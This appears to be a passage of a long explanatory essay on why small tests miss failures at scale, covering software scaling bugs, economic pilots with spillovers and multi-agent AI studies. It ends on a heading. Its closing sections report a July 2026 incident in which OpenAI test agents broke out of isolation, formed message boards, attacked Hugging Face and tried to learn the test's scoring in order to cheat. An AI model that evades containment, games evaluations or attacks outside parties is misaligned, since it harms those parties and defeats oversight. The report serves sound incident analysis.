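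Cassandra's developers fixed the first fault by making a calculation faster. They then divided each machine's data into as many as 256 parts, so the calculation had to process up to 256 times as many items, and the fix no longer worked. After a redesign, a later change made status messages wait for the same calculation, and the fault returned. Another version of it affected only customers who started 500 or more machines from scratch, because that ran a different part of the program. A test that added machines gradually would have missed it even at full size. The bugs in the study took an average of a month to fix.

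The researchers also found a cheaper test that runs all the nodes on one computer. In the first run, the heavy calculations are far too slow, but the researchers record each one's input, result and duration. In the second run, the program pauses for the recorded time instead of doing the calculation, then uses the recorded result. A paused program needs almost no processing power, so hundreds of nodes can pause at once without slowing one another down. The results were close to those from the larger test clusters. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method exposed known and unknown bugs at up to 512 nodes on one 16-core PC. However, the method replays only one recorded order of messages, and a different order might cause a different failure.

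### Testing with artificial and real load

A canary release tests a new version on current traffic, but a launch may attract far more. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* reports that on Christmas Eve 2011, people following Santa Claus on a map sent a Google satellite-image service 25 times its normal peak traffic, more than a million requests a second.

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, opened on 1 October 2013 without a gradual release. Far more people arrived than its managers had planned for or its testers had simulated. Visitors had to create an account before they could compare insurance plans, so people who only wanted to look at prices put the same load on the account system as those who wanted to buy. The account system could not keep up, and very few people enrolled on the first day. Opening in one state at a time would probably have exposed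 this bottleneck while fewer people depended on the site.

Simulated users can supply the right number of requests, but they often behave too simply. Google says that artificial load tests most of a program's code but few of the situations that build up in real use, such as a partly filled cache. Artificial load can also be dangerous, because a test of a billing system might charge real customers. Copying real traffic to a test system gives more natural requests, but if the copy and the original share a cache, each finds answers that the other has just stored, and both look faster than they are.

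Facebook tests with live traffic instead of simulated users. *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that repeatedly shifts real users' requests onto one or more data centres, checking for slow replies and errors before each further shift. The same method works with individual servers. If ten servers are each half busy, sending all their traffic to six of them makes those six 83 per cent busy. Facebook later ran 80,000 load tests a day across hundreds of services, according to @Scale's *Live Traffic Load-Testing*.

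This method doesn't test anything that all the data centres share, because the total traffic stays the same. It also measures only the maximum load a service can handle when nothing else goes wrong. In the retry example, a live test would correctly measure a capacity of 1,000 requests a second. An operator running at 700 would believe that 30 per cent was spare, although the service would already be at more than twice the highest load from which it always recovers. Kraken helped Facebook raise its hardware utilisation by over 20 per cent, which saves money but can leave less capacity for recovery.

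To find the lower limit, testers have to cause a short fault at each load and see whether the service recovers. If that is too risky with real users, they can calculate the limit instead. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing models, simulations and imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, proposes a simpler model for this. Neither approach can account for a retry rule that engineers forget to include in the model.

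### Limiting retries and turning users away

Allowing fewer retries raises the load from which the service always recovers, but more users then notice small random faults.

| Retries allowed | Requests lost if 1% of attempts fail at random | Load below which the service always recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 a second |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 a second |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 333 a second |
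| 4 | 1 in 10 billion | 200 a second |

A better compromise is to limit retries as a share of all traffic. If retries from all clients together can add no more than 10 per cent to the load, even during a complete failure, clients can still retry after isolated failures, and the service recovers from any load below about 909 requests a second.

Engineers have to count retries across the whole system. If a request passes through three services in turn, and each makes up to three attempts to reach the next stage, one request can become 27 at the last stage. That stage would be certain to recover only if original requests fell below 37 a second. Testing each service alone would show only a threefold increase, which seems harmless.

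Once a service is stuck, operators usually have to shed load, which means refusing some requests. They did so in more than half of the public failures that Huang and colleagues studied. In the example with 600 new requests a second, operators would have to turn away about 45 per cent of users to get below 333 a second, and keep them away until the queue had cleared. Huang and colleagues point out that operators who don't understand what sustains the failure can't easily tell how much load to remove.

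The service can do better by discarding requests whose clients have already given up, so that all its work is useful again. It can answer 1,000 requests a second while only 600 new ones arrive, so it recovers without turning anyone away for long. This works only if discarding a request takes much less work than answering it.

### Cells that never outgrow their tests

Companies can also divide a service into cells, each a complete copy with its own servers and database, and send each user to one of them. This keeps each cell within the size at which they tested it. If engineers have tested a cell with 50,000 users, a service for a million users needs 20 cells, and the company adds more cells as the service grows instead of enlarging the existing ones.

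Cells also make a canary release more informative. When engineers give the new version to everyone in one cell, all of that cell's database queries come from the new version. In the earlier example, the database would fail in the first cell, affecting 5 per cent of users, instead of failing for everyone halfway through the release.

The main drawback is that cells need more spare capacity, because a busy cell cannot use a quiet one's capacity. Suppose each of the 20 cells receives 1,000 requests a second on average, with independent variations of about 100 (one standard deviation), and the company keeps three times that variation in reserve. Each cell needs capacity for 1,300 requests a second, or 26,000 in total. A single shared service would need only about 21,300, because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out. The cells therefore need 22 per cent more capacity than the shared service.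 A single customer may also be too large for any cell.

Some part of the system still has to direct each user to the right cell, and that part grows with the whole service. Engineers need to test it with the full number of users, even if it does very little for each one. Cells can also all fail together if they accept the same faulty policy record within seconds, as Google's regions did in June 2025. Engineers therefore need to send configuration and data to one cell first, as they do with software, and wait long enough to see the result.

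## Trying a policy in part of an economy

Dividing a service into cells keeps the users of one cell from slowing down the users of another. A government testing a policy can seldom separate people this way, because trial participants look for the same jobs and buy in the same shops as everyone else. Therefore, even if a randomised pilot accurately measures a policy's effect on its participants, the effect may be different when the policy covers the whole population.

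A hypothetical town has 1,000 job seekers and 400 vacancies, so 40 per cent find work without help. The job centre picks 100 people at random and coaches them for interviews, and 60 of them get jobs. That leaves 340 jobs for the other 900, whose success rate falls to 37.8 per cent. The evaluators compare the two groups and report that coaching raises a person's chance of a job by 22 points. The town then coaches all 1,000 people, but 400 find work, the same number as before, because there are still only 400 vacancies.

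The evaluators counted correctly. The 100 coached people did get 20 more jobs than they would have without coaching, but all 20 jobs would otherwise have gone to the other 900. Each of those 900 people's chance of getting a job fell by only 2.2 percentage points, which nobody in the town would notice. Because the evaluators compared the coached people with people whom the coaching had harmed, they counted this loss as part of the benefit.

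A randomised trial normally assumes that treating one person does not affect another. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Let $W_i$ be 1 if person $i$ receives the treatment and 0 if not. Under the assumption, that person's outcome is $Y_i(W_i)$. In the town it is $Y_i(W_1,\dots,W_N)$, because it depends on who else gets coaching. The average effect of a full programme is then

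$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big[\,Y_i(1,1,\dots,1)-Y_i(0,0,\dots,0)\,\big]$$

A pilot in one town treats some people and leaves out others, so it does not show what would happen if everyone were treated or if no one were. Choosing the treated people at random makes the two groups alike at the start, but people in one group can still compete with people in the other afterwards.

### A tuition subsidy that lowers graduates' pay

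Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, trace the assumption that treating one person does not affect others to drug trials, where it usually holds. To see how badly it can mislead in economics, they simulated a $500 increase in tuition subsidies in an economy resembling the United States of the mid-1980s. College attendance rose by 5.3 per cent with wages held fixed, as in most evaluations, but by only 0.46 per cent when wages could adjust. More graduates lowered the pay advantage of a degree, so fewer people found college worthwhile.

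A simplified equation shows how the two figures relate. Suppose attendance rises by $r$ for each dollar that college becomes more attractive, and each unit of extra attendance lowers the value of a degree by $d$ dollars. With a subsidy of $s$, the rise in attendance $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta=r(s-d\Delta)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta=\frac{rs}{1+rd}$$

A pilot in one town measures $rs$, because a few hundred extra graduates hardly change national pay. The effect falls from 5.3 per cent to 0.46 per cent only if $rd$ is about 10.5, so falling pay cancels about 91 per cent of the subsidy's attraction. A larger pilot in the same town would estimate $r$ more precisely but could not estimate $d$.

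If wages stayed fixed, a $5,000 subsidy would lead 23.6 per cent of the population to switch to college. If wages adjusted, 2.5 per cent would switch to college and 0.3 per cent would leave it. The subsidy also changes the lifetime earnings of people who don't change their plans. Those who would attend college either way earn about $7,700 less, while those who never attend earn about $9,500 more because workers without degrees become scarcer. These earnings figures leave out the taxes that pay for the subsidy. An evaluator who used either group as an unaffected comparison would mismeasure the subsidy's effect.

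These results come from a model and depend on what students expect. If students foresee the fall in graduate pay, attendance rises very little even in the short run. Heckman and colleagues found that the short-run rise is much closer to the fixed-wage estimate if students assume that today's wages will last. The early years of a national programme could therefore seem to confirm the pilot's results.

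### Coaching a different share of people in each area

Researchers can measure the effect on untreated people if they have many separate areas. In a saturation design, they randomly choose what share of people to treat in each area, then randomly choose which people to treat. The table applies this design to towns like the one above, assuming that a coached person is always 1.59 times as likely to get a job as an uncoached one, as in the trial of 100.

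| Share coached | Coached people who find work | Uncoached people who find work | Gap between them | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40.0% | – | 400 |
| 25% | 55.4% | 34.9% | 20.5 points | 400 |
| 50% | 49.1% | 30.9% | 18.2 points | 400 |
| 75% | 44.1% | 27.8% | 16.3 points | 400 |
| 100% | 40.0% | – | – | 400 |

The direct effect is the difference between coached and uncoached people in the same town, and it is positive in every town that has both. The spillover is the difference between uncoached people in a partly coached town and people in a town with no coaching. It grows from a loss of 5.1 points to a loss of 12.2. The effect of the whole programme is the difference between fully coached towns and towns with no coaching, which here is zero.

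Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, ran such an experiment in France. Private agencies coached young people who had at least a two-year degree and had been looking for work for six months or more. The researchers offered coaching to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of those eligible in each of 235 local labour markets. About a third of those offered coaching accepted.

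Eight months later, among people who had been unemployed at the start, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those without an offer in the same areas. But those without an offer were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than people in the untouched areas. Most of the apparent gain was therefore a loss to the comparison group.

Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people the agencies coached, 36 more had a stable job after eight months. The same areas had 2,300 uncoached people for every 1,000 coached, and 48 fewer of them had stable jobs as a result. An evaluation that ignored displacement would have estimated a gain of 57 jobs. The estimate of 48 is uncertain, and zero net effect is well within the margin of error. By twelve months, the coached people no longer had an advantage.

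Displacement reached 7.7 points in areas with high unemployment during the 2008 recession, while elsewhere the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Conventional models of the labour market predict no displacement, because employers create enough new jobs when people search harder. Crépon and colleagues prefer a model in which each additional worker adds less to output, so employers create fewer jobs than there are new applicants. A pilot in a single town would show a gain under either theory. The French results favour the second, although the displacement appeared mainly among men and the researchers could not explain why.

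### Why measuring spillovers takes so many areas

*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) places the saturation design between two extremes. One extreme treats the same share of people in every area, which lets researchers measure the direct effect precisely but gives them no areas with different shares to compare. The other treats everyone in some areas and no one in the rest, so the total effect includes spillovers, but researchers have fewer independent comparisons.

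The cost in statistical power can be large. Imagine an experiment about the size of the French one, with 50 job seekers in each of 235 areas. If a share $p$ of them find work and people in the same area have slightly similar outcomes, with correlation $\rho$, the variance of an area's average is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

where $m$ is the number of people. For $p=0.4$, $m=50$ and $\rho=0.02$, this is 0.0095, nearly twice what it would be if the 50 people were independent. With 47 areas at each of five shares, the difference between two shares has a standard error of 2.0 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, it must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points.

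If the researchers gave up measuring spillovers and coached half the people in every area, they could detect a direct effect of about 2.5 points with the same number of people. To detect the invented town's 2.2-point loss, they would need about 300 areas instead of 47 at each of the two shares they compared.

Another weakness of the French experiment was that it varied coverage only slightly. Eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young job seekers on average, so offering coaching to 75 per cent of them instead of 25 per cent raised the share of all young job seekers offered it by only 9.5 points. About a third accepted, so the share actually coached rose by about 3 points. Crépon and colleagues could not show that displacement grew with the share of people offered coaching. They compared all the treated areas together with the untreated ones, which gave them more statistical power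 but no estimate of how displacement rises with coverage.

Better designs can recover some of the lost power. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) shows how to choose the assignment and the estimation method together, and reports large gains over a saturation design in a setting based on a Kenyan cash-transfer experiment. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) covers how to test the results. A randomisation test repeats the random draw many times on a computer and checks how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one.

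### Neighbours who gain as well

The wider effects of a programme can also be favourable, and an ordinary pilot then underestimates its benefits. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied payments of about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. They divided 653 villages into 68 groups, then randomly chose two thirds of the villages in 33 groups and one third in the other 35 to receive payments. In the peak year, payments equalled more than 15 per cent of the treated villages' output.

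Eighteen months after payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they would have without the programme. Recipients' spending was up by a similar amount at that point. A trial that compared recipients with their neighbours would therefore have found almost no gain, although both groups were better off. (Recipients had probably gained more in the first months after the payments.)

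The money moved through local businesses, which sold more and paid more in wages. Prices rose by only 0.1 per cent on average, and Egger and colleagues suggest this was because many firms had spare capacity. A typical business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour, so a mill owner waiting for someone to bring grain could serve more people without buying another mill. The researchers estimate that each dollar paid out raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

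Paul Niehaus, who worked on the study, co-founded GiveDirectly, the charity that made the payments. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering their analysis plans beforehand and using their own staff to survey households. The larger problem is applying the $2.50 to a national programme. The money came from donors outside the area and amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of Kenya's output. If the government taxed Kenyans to pay every poor household, taxpayers would spend less, and recipients' extra spending could use up the idle capacity that had kept prices steady.

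Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, found wider benefits from improving India's rural employment scheme, which offers households up to 100 days of paid work a year. The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced a new payment card that reduced theft and delays. The researchers randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts of about 62,500 people each received it. The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14 per cent and reduced poverty by 26 per cent. Only 14 per cent of the extra income came from the scheme, and the rest mainly from higher private wages and more private jobs.

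Higher wages and more jobs can occur together when workers have few employers to choose from. Suppose a landowner employs ten people at 100 rupees a day and would have to offer everyone 105 to attract an eleventh. The eleventh worker would add 155 rupees to the daily wage bill, so the landowner does not hire someone whose work is worth 140. If the public scheme becomes reliable and nobody will work for less than 105, the landowner has to pay the first ten 105 even without hiring anyone else. The eleventh worker then adds only 105 to the wage bill, so the landowner hires them. Muralidharan and colleagues found larger employment gains where a few people owned most of the land, which supports this explanation. They also found that the return on land fell, so landowners probably lost some income.

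In a 2020 version of the study, Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that wages were 6.5 per cent higher in the reformed sub-districts than in the others. Wages had also risen in unreformed places near reformed ones, and after correcting for this the researchers put the increase at 10.6 per cent. If they had given the cards to randomly chosen individuals within a village, they would have missed most of the benefit, because everyone there faced the same higher wages.

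### When one market covers every area

A saturation design works only if the areas are separate markets. *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) notes that saturation designs give inaccurate estimates when the areas are not separate. The paper is about networks of connected people, but the problem is easy to see in the invented towns.

Suppose ten such towns are within commuting distance of one another, so that 10,000 people compete for 4,000 jobs across the region. Researchers coach nobody in two towns, a quarter of job seekers in two others, and so on up to everyone in the last two, so half of the region's job seekers are coached. Wherever they live, 49.1 per cent of coached people and 30.9 per cent of uncoached people find work. Because the rate for uncoached people doesn't vary with the share of their town that is coached, the researchers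 conclude that there is no displacement. Fully coached towns do 18 points better than uncoached ones, which seems to show that full coverage works, even though the programme has created no jobs.

Adding more towns from the same region would only make this false result more precise, because no place in the experiment shows what would have happened without coaching. An experiment on tuition subsidies would have the same problem if graduates look for work nationwide, as would one in a single online market where AI agents trade with customers everywhere.

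In the study by Egger and colleagues, an average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages. They therefore measured how much money had reached households at increasing distances, and found that for nearly all outcomes the payments within 2 km were enough to explain the differences. But they point out that their comparison would miss any small effect that every payment had on the whole study area. They found similar results when they allowed for effects from up to 6 km away, though with much more uncertainty. This makes it less likely that they missed an effect that fades with distance, but their comparison would still miss a change in a national price, because it would reach every village equally.

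### Working out prices that the pilot did not change

To predict such a change, economists have to add information about the market. Suppose 1,000 households buy eggs at 10 shillings each, and a cash grant makes a household want two more a week at that price. Each one-shilling rise in price reduces total demand by 300 eggs and brings another 700 to market. If a share $\pi$ of households receives the grant, the price rises until the market clears:

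$$2000\,\pi=(300+700)\,\Delta p\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta p=2\pi$$

In an example with 1,000 households, a policy leads each household to want two more eggs at the current price. Each one-shilling rise in the price reduces demand by 300 eggs and increases supply by 700. If a pilot covers 1 per cent of households, the price rises by only 0.02 shillings, and each household in the pilot buys about two more eggs. If the policy covers every household, the price rises by 2 shillings, and the average household buys only 1.4 more. The pilot can measure the two-egg increase, but estimates of how demand and supply respond to price have to come from another source.

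Researchers can measure how people respond to prices by varying prices at random, for example by giving some buyers discounts. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) describes several recent studies that do this. Its own method covers small policy changes, so it is better suited to deciding whether to extend a programme slightly than to predicting the effects of full coverage. *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (2026) divides the effect of treating slightly more people into a direct effect, spillovers on neighbours and the effect of a market-wide price. This division is useful because a saturation design can measure the spillovers on neighbours, while estimating the price effect requires a model.

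*Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same reasoning to choosing which groups should receive price coupons. Each group's outcome depends on the other groups' coupons only through prices. The calculation is manageable because the researcher needs to track a few prices instead of every possible combination of recipients. However, it leaves out anything people pass on outside the market, such as advice or an infection.

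Some markets have written rules that make prediction easier. In Chile, a central system assigns pupils to schools, and researchers gave some families information about school quality. If all families had it, more would apply to the best schools and some would not get in. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (2025) shows how to estimate the effect of informing everyone from a single such market. This is possible because families affect one another only through the admission cutoffs, and the assignment rules determine how those cutoffs move. The method doesn't carry over to the job seekers, because employers follow no common rule in hiring.

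*Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) separates what an experiment can establish by itself from what requires further assumptions. A large experiment on a network of people can be treated as many overlapping local experiments, which give average direct and spillover effects. Using these to estimate the effects of a full programme requires further assumptions about how the market responds.

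The main objection to models is that pilot results often fit bad models as well as good ones. The two theories of the labour market could both fit the results of a coaching pilot and still give opposite forecasts for full coverage. Model forecasts can rarely be checked against a later experiment, but one for rural Kenya can. A simulation of cash transfers there predicted that each dollar would raise local activity by $1.60 to $1.90, and Egger and colleagues later measured an increase of $2.50. The simulation correctly predicted that the wider effects would be favourable but underestimated their size.

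### Measuring while the programme grows

Economists also study policies that governments have introduced in some places for their own reasons. These natural experiments can involve far more people than a researcher could afford to treat, but the places with the policy may differ in other ways from those without it. Crépon and colleagues cite a British study of help for unemployed young people that found no significant effect on ineligible people nearby, and a Danish one that found hints of substantial harm to untreated job seekers. Nobody in either country had randomised how many people received help in each place. Muralidharan and colleagues report the same problem in India, where earlier studies of the employment scheme often reached opposing conclusions depending on their data and methods.

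Randomising the order in which areas join, as Andhra Pradesh did, removes much of this doubt. But the comparison lasts only until the remaining areas join, which gave the researchers in India about two years. Slow changes may take longer than that to appear. A change that reaches the whole country at once affects both groups, so comparing them does not reveal it.

Before they expand a pilot, officials can also decide what total they will check afterward. In the invented town, the pilot's 100 participants got 20 extra jobs. If those jobs were new, coaching 500 people should raise the number of filled jobs in the town from 400 to about 500. If the number stays near 400, the coaching is only changing who gets hired. This test can't reliably judge the pilot itself, because the town could easily gain or lose 20 jobs for other reasons. At the larger size, officials can use the test without a model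 of the labour market, but a recession or a new factory could still mislead them unless they also count jobs in similar towns.

### The same contract under a different employer

A pilot's results can also fail to carry over because a different organisation runs the full programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested hiring teachers on short contracts in a trial across 192 state primary schools. The charity World Vision ran the scheme in 64 schools, the government ran it in another 64, and the remaining 64 got no extra teacher. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations where the charity ran the scheme but did not measurably change where the government ran it, although the contracts were the same.

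Size cannot directly explain this gap, since the charity and the government each had 64 schools. The government visited its schools less often and paid its teachers later. A small trial can reveal such problems if the body that will run the full programme also runs part of the trial. A pilot run only by the charity would have missed them, however many schools it included.

The plan's size may still have had an indirect effect. The government planned to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues found signs that the dispute made teachers in the government's pilot schools doubt that their jobs depended on good work. A plan for only 64 schools would probably not have provoked the union. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of this reaction from that of ordinary administrative weakness, because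 the government ran its pilot schools during the national dispute.

Political pressure also brought the national hiring forward to October 2010, four months after the pilot began and a year before it ended. Some versions of the contract did raise test scores under the government. The largest gain overall, 0.4 standard deviations, came from combining higher pay with training for the parents and staff who oversaw the teacher, although only 16 schools had that combination. The government did not adopt the successful versions in the national programme.

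## Judging AI deployments and plans that act across an economy

An AI system that sets prices or screens job applicants for a whole country is partly released software and partly an economic policy. A rollout to a few thousand users can reveal many of its ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor test of what happens when most companies use the same model, or when AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) deal mainly with one another. It also cannot show what happens once nobody is left who could take over the work again.

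*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures among several AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven risk factors, including network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency, in which a group of agents has goals or abilities that its members lack. Testing one agent alone can't produce any of these failures, since each takes at least two. It is harder to say how many agents they require, and only a few experiments have varied the number.

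### When thousands of companies use one model

If thousands of companies use the same model, one flaw can affect all of them on the same day, as one frequency setting affected Germany's solar inverters. Using several models helps only if they fail at different times. Suppose four models each handle a quarter of a country's deliveries, and each fails on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, all four fail together on one day in 100 million. If a tenth of each model's failures come from a shared flaw, all four fail together on one day in 1,000.

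Dung and Mai make the same argument about safety measures. Developers often combine several protections so that one will catch what another misses, but this helps less when the protections tend to fail on the same cases. For instance, two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same harmful request.

A six-month pilot of the four delivery models would measure the 1 per cent failure rate fairly well, but would have only about a one-in-six chance of including a day on which all four failed. Testers could find shared flaws more quickly by giving all four models the same unusual inputs and counting how often they fail on the same ones, but they would find only the flaws that those inputs trigger.

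### Groups that develop a bias their members lack

A group of agents can settle on a preference that none of them showed alone. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and had each choose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions included its last five meetings but did not mention that it belonged to a group. The models were three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of 24 agreed on a single letter with every model, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

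When the only choices were Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first meeting, statistically no different from chance. By the third meeting the figure was 56.3 per cent. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. This imbalance spread a little with each meeting until the whole group used M.

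Testing only first choices would have missed the bias, but a tester could have found it in a single agent by giving it invented histories.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to change an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2, and also depended on which letter the group had started with. A share of disruptive agents that is safe for one model may therefore be far from safe for another. The figures do not rank the models fairly, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings and the researchers tested them over a different length of time.

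Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the size of the group, using four models and pairs of words instead of letters. In small groups, chance early on could lead the agents to agree on either word. In larger groups the effects of chance averaged out and the agents settled on the same word more often, until above a certain size they did so every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, a single agent based on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a trial with five agents would have missed the reversal.

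Running 10,000 language models at once would have cost too much, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that drew their choices from this record. The results agreed closely with direct runs of the models. This works because the list of histories is short. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have $4^5=1{,}024$ different full memories. With ten words it could have 10 billion, and an agent that reads emails and browses the web has too many possible histories to list.

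### Groups too large to agree

Larger groups became more predictable in the word game, but in another experiment they stopped reaching agreement. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two opinions at random. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the other agents' current opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents had no reason to prefer either opinion and received no reward for agreeing.

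Let $m$ be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold B. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the majority force because it measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When opinion is almost evenly split, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is roughly $\beta m$, so the expected lead of A over B after everyone has chosen again is about $\beta m$. This is larger than $m$ only if $\beta$ is above 1. Suppose 60 per cent of agents hold A, so $m$ is 0.2. About 69 per cent will choose A next time if $\beta$ is 2, so the majority grows, but only 55 per cent will if $\beta$ is 0.5, so the majority shrinks.

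Complete agreement takes a stronger majority force in a larger group. Even when everyone agrees, each agent still switches with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents therefore produces about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters per round, which is below one only if

$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N$$

If $\beta$ is 2, ten agents produce a dissenter about every five rounds, while a hundred produce nearly two per round. The larger group fails to agree only because more agents can dissent, though each is as reliable as before. In most of the models, $\beta$ also fell as the group grew, which made agreement even harder.

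De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could readily agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for ready agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. Some of these estimates rest on very few runs. For example, the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo only once at 1,000 agents.

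*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to agents finding it harder to judge the size of the majority in a large group, which lowers $\beta$. It presents the evidence for this as motivation, not proof. De Marzo and colleagues had found that models were about equally good at simple counting whatever the length of the list, so the problem is probably not just an inability to count. The 2026 paper also quotes a critical size of about 50 for Llama 3 70B, defined as the group size at which $\beta$ falls to 1. Unanimity becomes unlikely at a smaller size than this.

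The number of agents at which behaviour changes depends on the task as well as the model. Agents that met in pairs and earned points for matching agreed in groups of any size up to 200, while agents that read a list and earned nothing could fail to agree in a group of 50. The task also determines whether agreement is good. It helps a fleet of delivery vehicles, but it doesn't help customers when the agents represent suppliers that should compete on price. A company that replaces its model with a more capable one may therefore need to repeat the test at every group size.

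### Buying and selling through agents

Shops and customers have begun to use agents, but usually only one side of a sale has an agent, and the other is a person or an ordinary website. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated market, built at Microsoft, to study what happens when both sides use agents. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions and pay, while the businesses' agents answer and make offers. The customers and the businesses (Mexican restaurants and building contractors) are all invented.

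The best models came close to giving customers the greatest possible benefit, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

This bias could have a larger effect in a real market than it did in the simulation. If only one customer in fifty uses an agent, a restaurant gains little by answering agents a second faster. If every customer used one, restaurants would have a strong reason to spend money on fast replies instead of good food. A pilot would show which offers agents accept today, but restaurants would not yet have changed their offers. Testers can check for the bias directly by sending an agent a mediocre offer first and a better one ten seconds later.

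The simulations leave out most of what people would do in response. Real businesses can close, sue or switch to another supplier, and customers who get a bad meal can stop using the agent that chose it. In both naming studies, every agent ran on the same model and met others at random. Real agents will run on a mixture of models and deal repeatedly with the same few partners, which could slow the spread of a convention or let several survive. The experiments also used older models than those in use in 2026. The results are useful for finding mechanisms to test, but not for predicting the number of agents at which a real market will change.

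### Did the number of agents cause the attack of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills. The company meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not part of the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

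METR found good evidence that the agents, by working as a group, achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Some agents carried out experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, and the others used the results. A lone agent would have nothing to gain from such an experiment. Among agents already active on the message board, the share taking part rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them reported a breakthrough.

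This shows that the attack benefited from more than one agent, but not that it needed 1,200. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a useful discovery. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.999^{1200}\approx 70\%$$

In this invented case, an average of 1.2 of the 1,200 agents have the discovery if they are isolated. If they can send messages, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 1,200 have it, which gives an average of about 840. A test with ten connected agents would produce the discovery only 1 per cent of the time, so the system would usually look harmless. Adding agents makes the discovery more likely, and the message board lets all of them use it.

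METR describes other likely causes. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. The agents also shared a software download system that did not keep its users separate. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to work together in some situations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists cheating on tests and persistence in its headings as lessons for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

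To separate these causes, someone would have to repeat the test with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with and without a way to communicate, and with both solvable and impossible tasks. METR could not do this for the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, and METR relied heavily on another OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack to read the records.

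Some evidence suggests that the communication was not a fluke. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the shared download system while dealing with a flaw that had given agents administrator access to it. The switch erased an earlier message board, but agents did not need the flaw to post messages, and by 8 July those in the new test had started other boards. The conditions that OpenAI recreated were therefore enough for agents to begin communicating again, though this does not show how many agents the attack required.

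### Relying on systems that nobody can switch off

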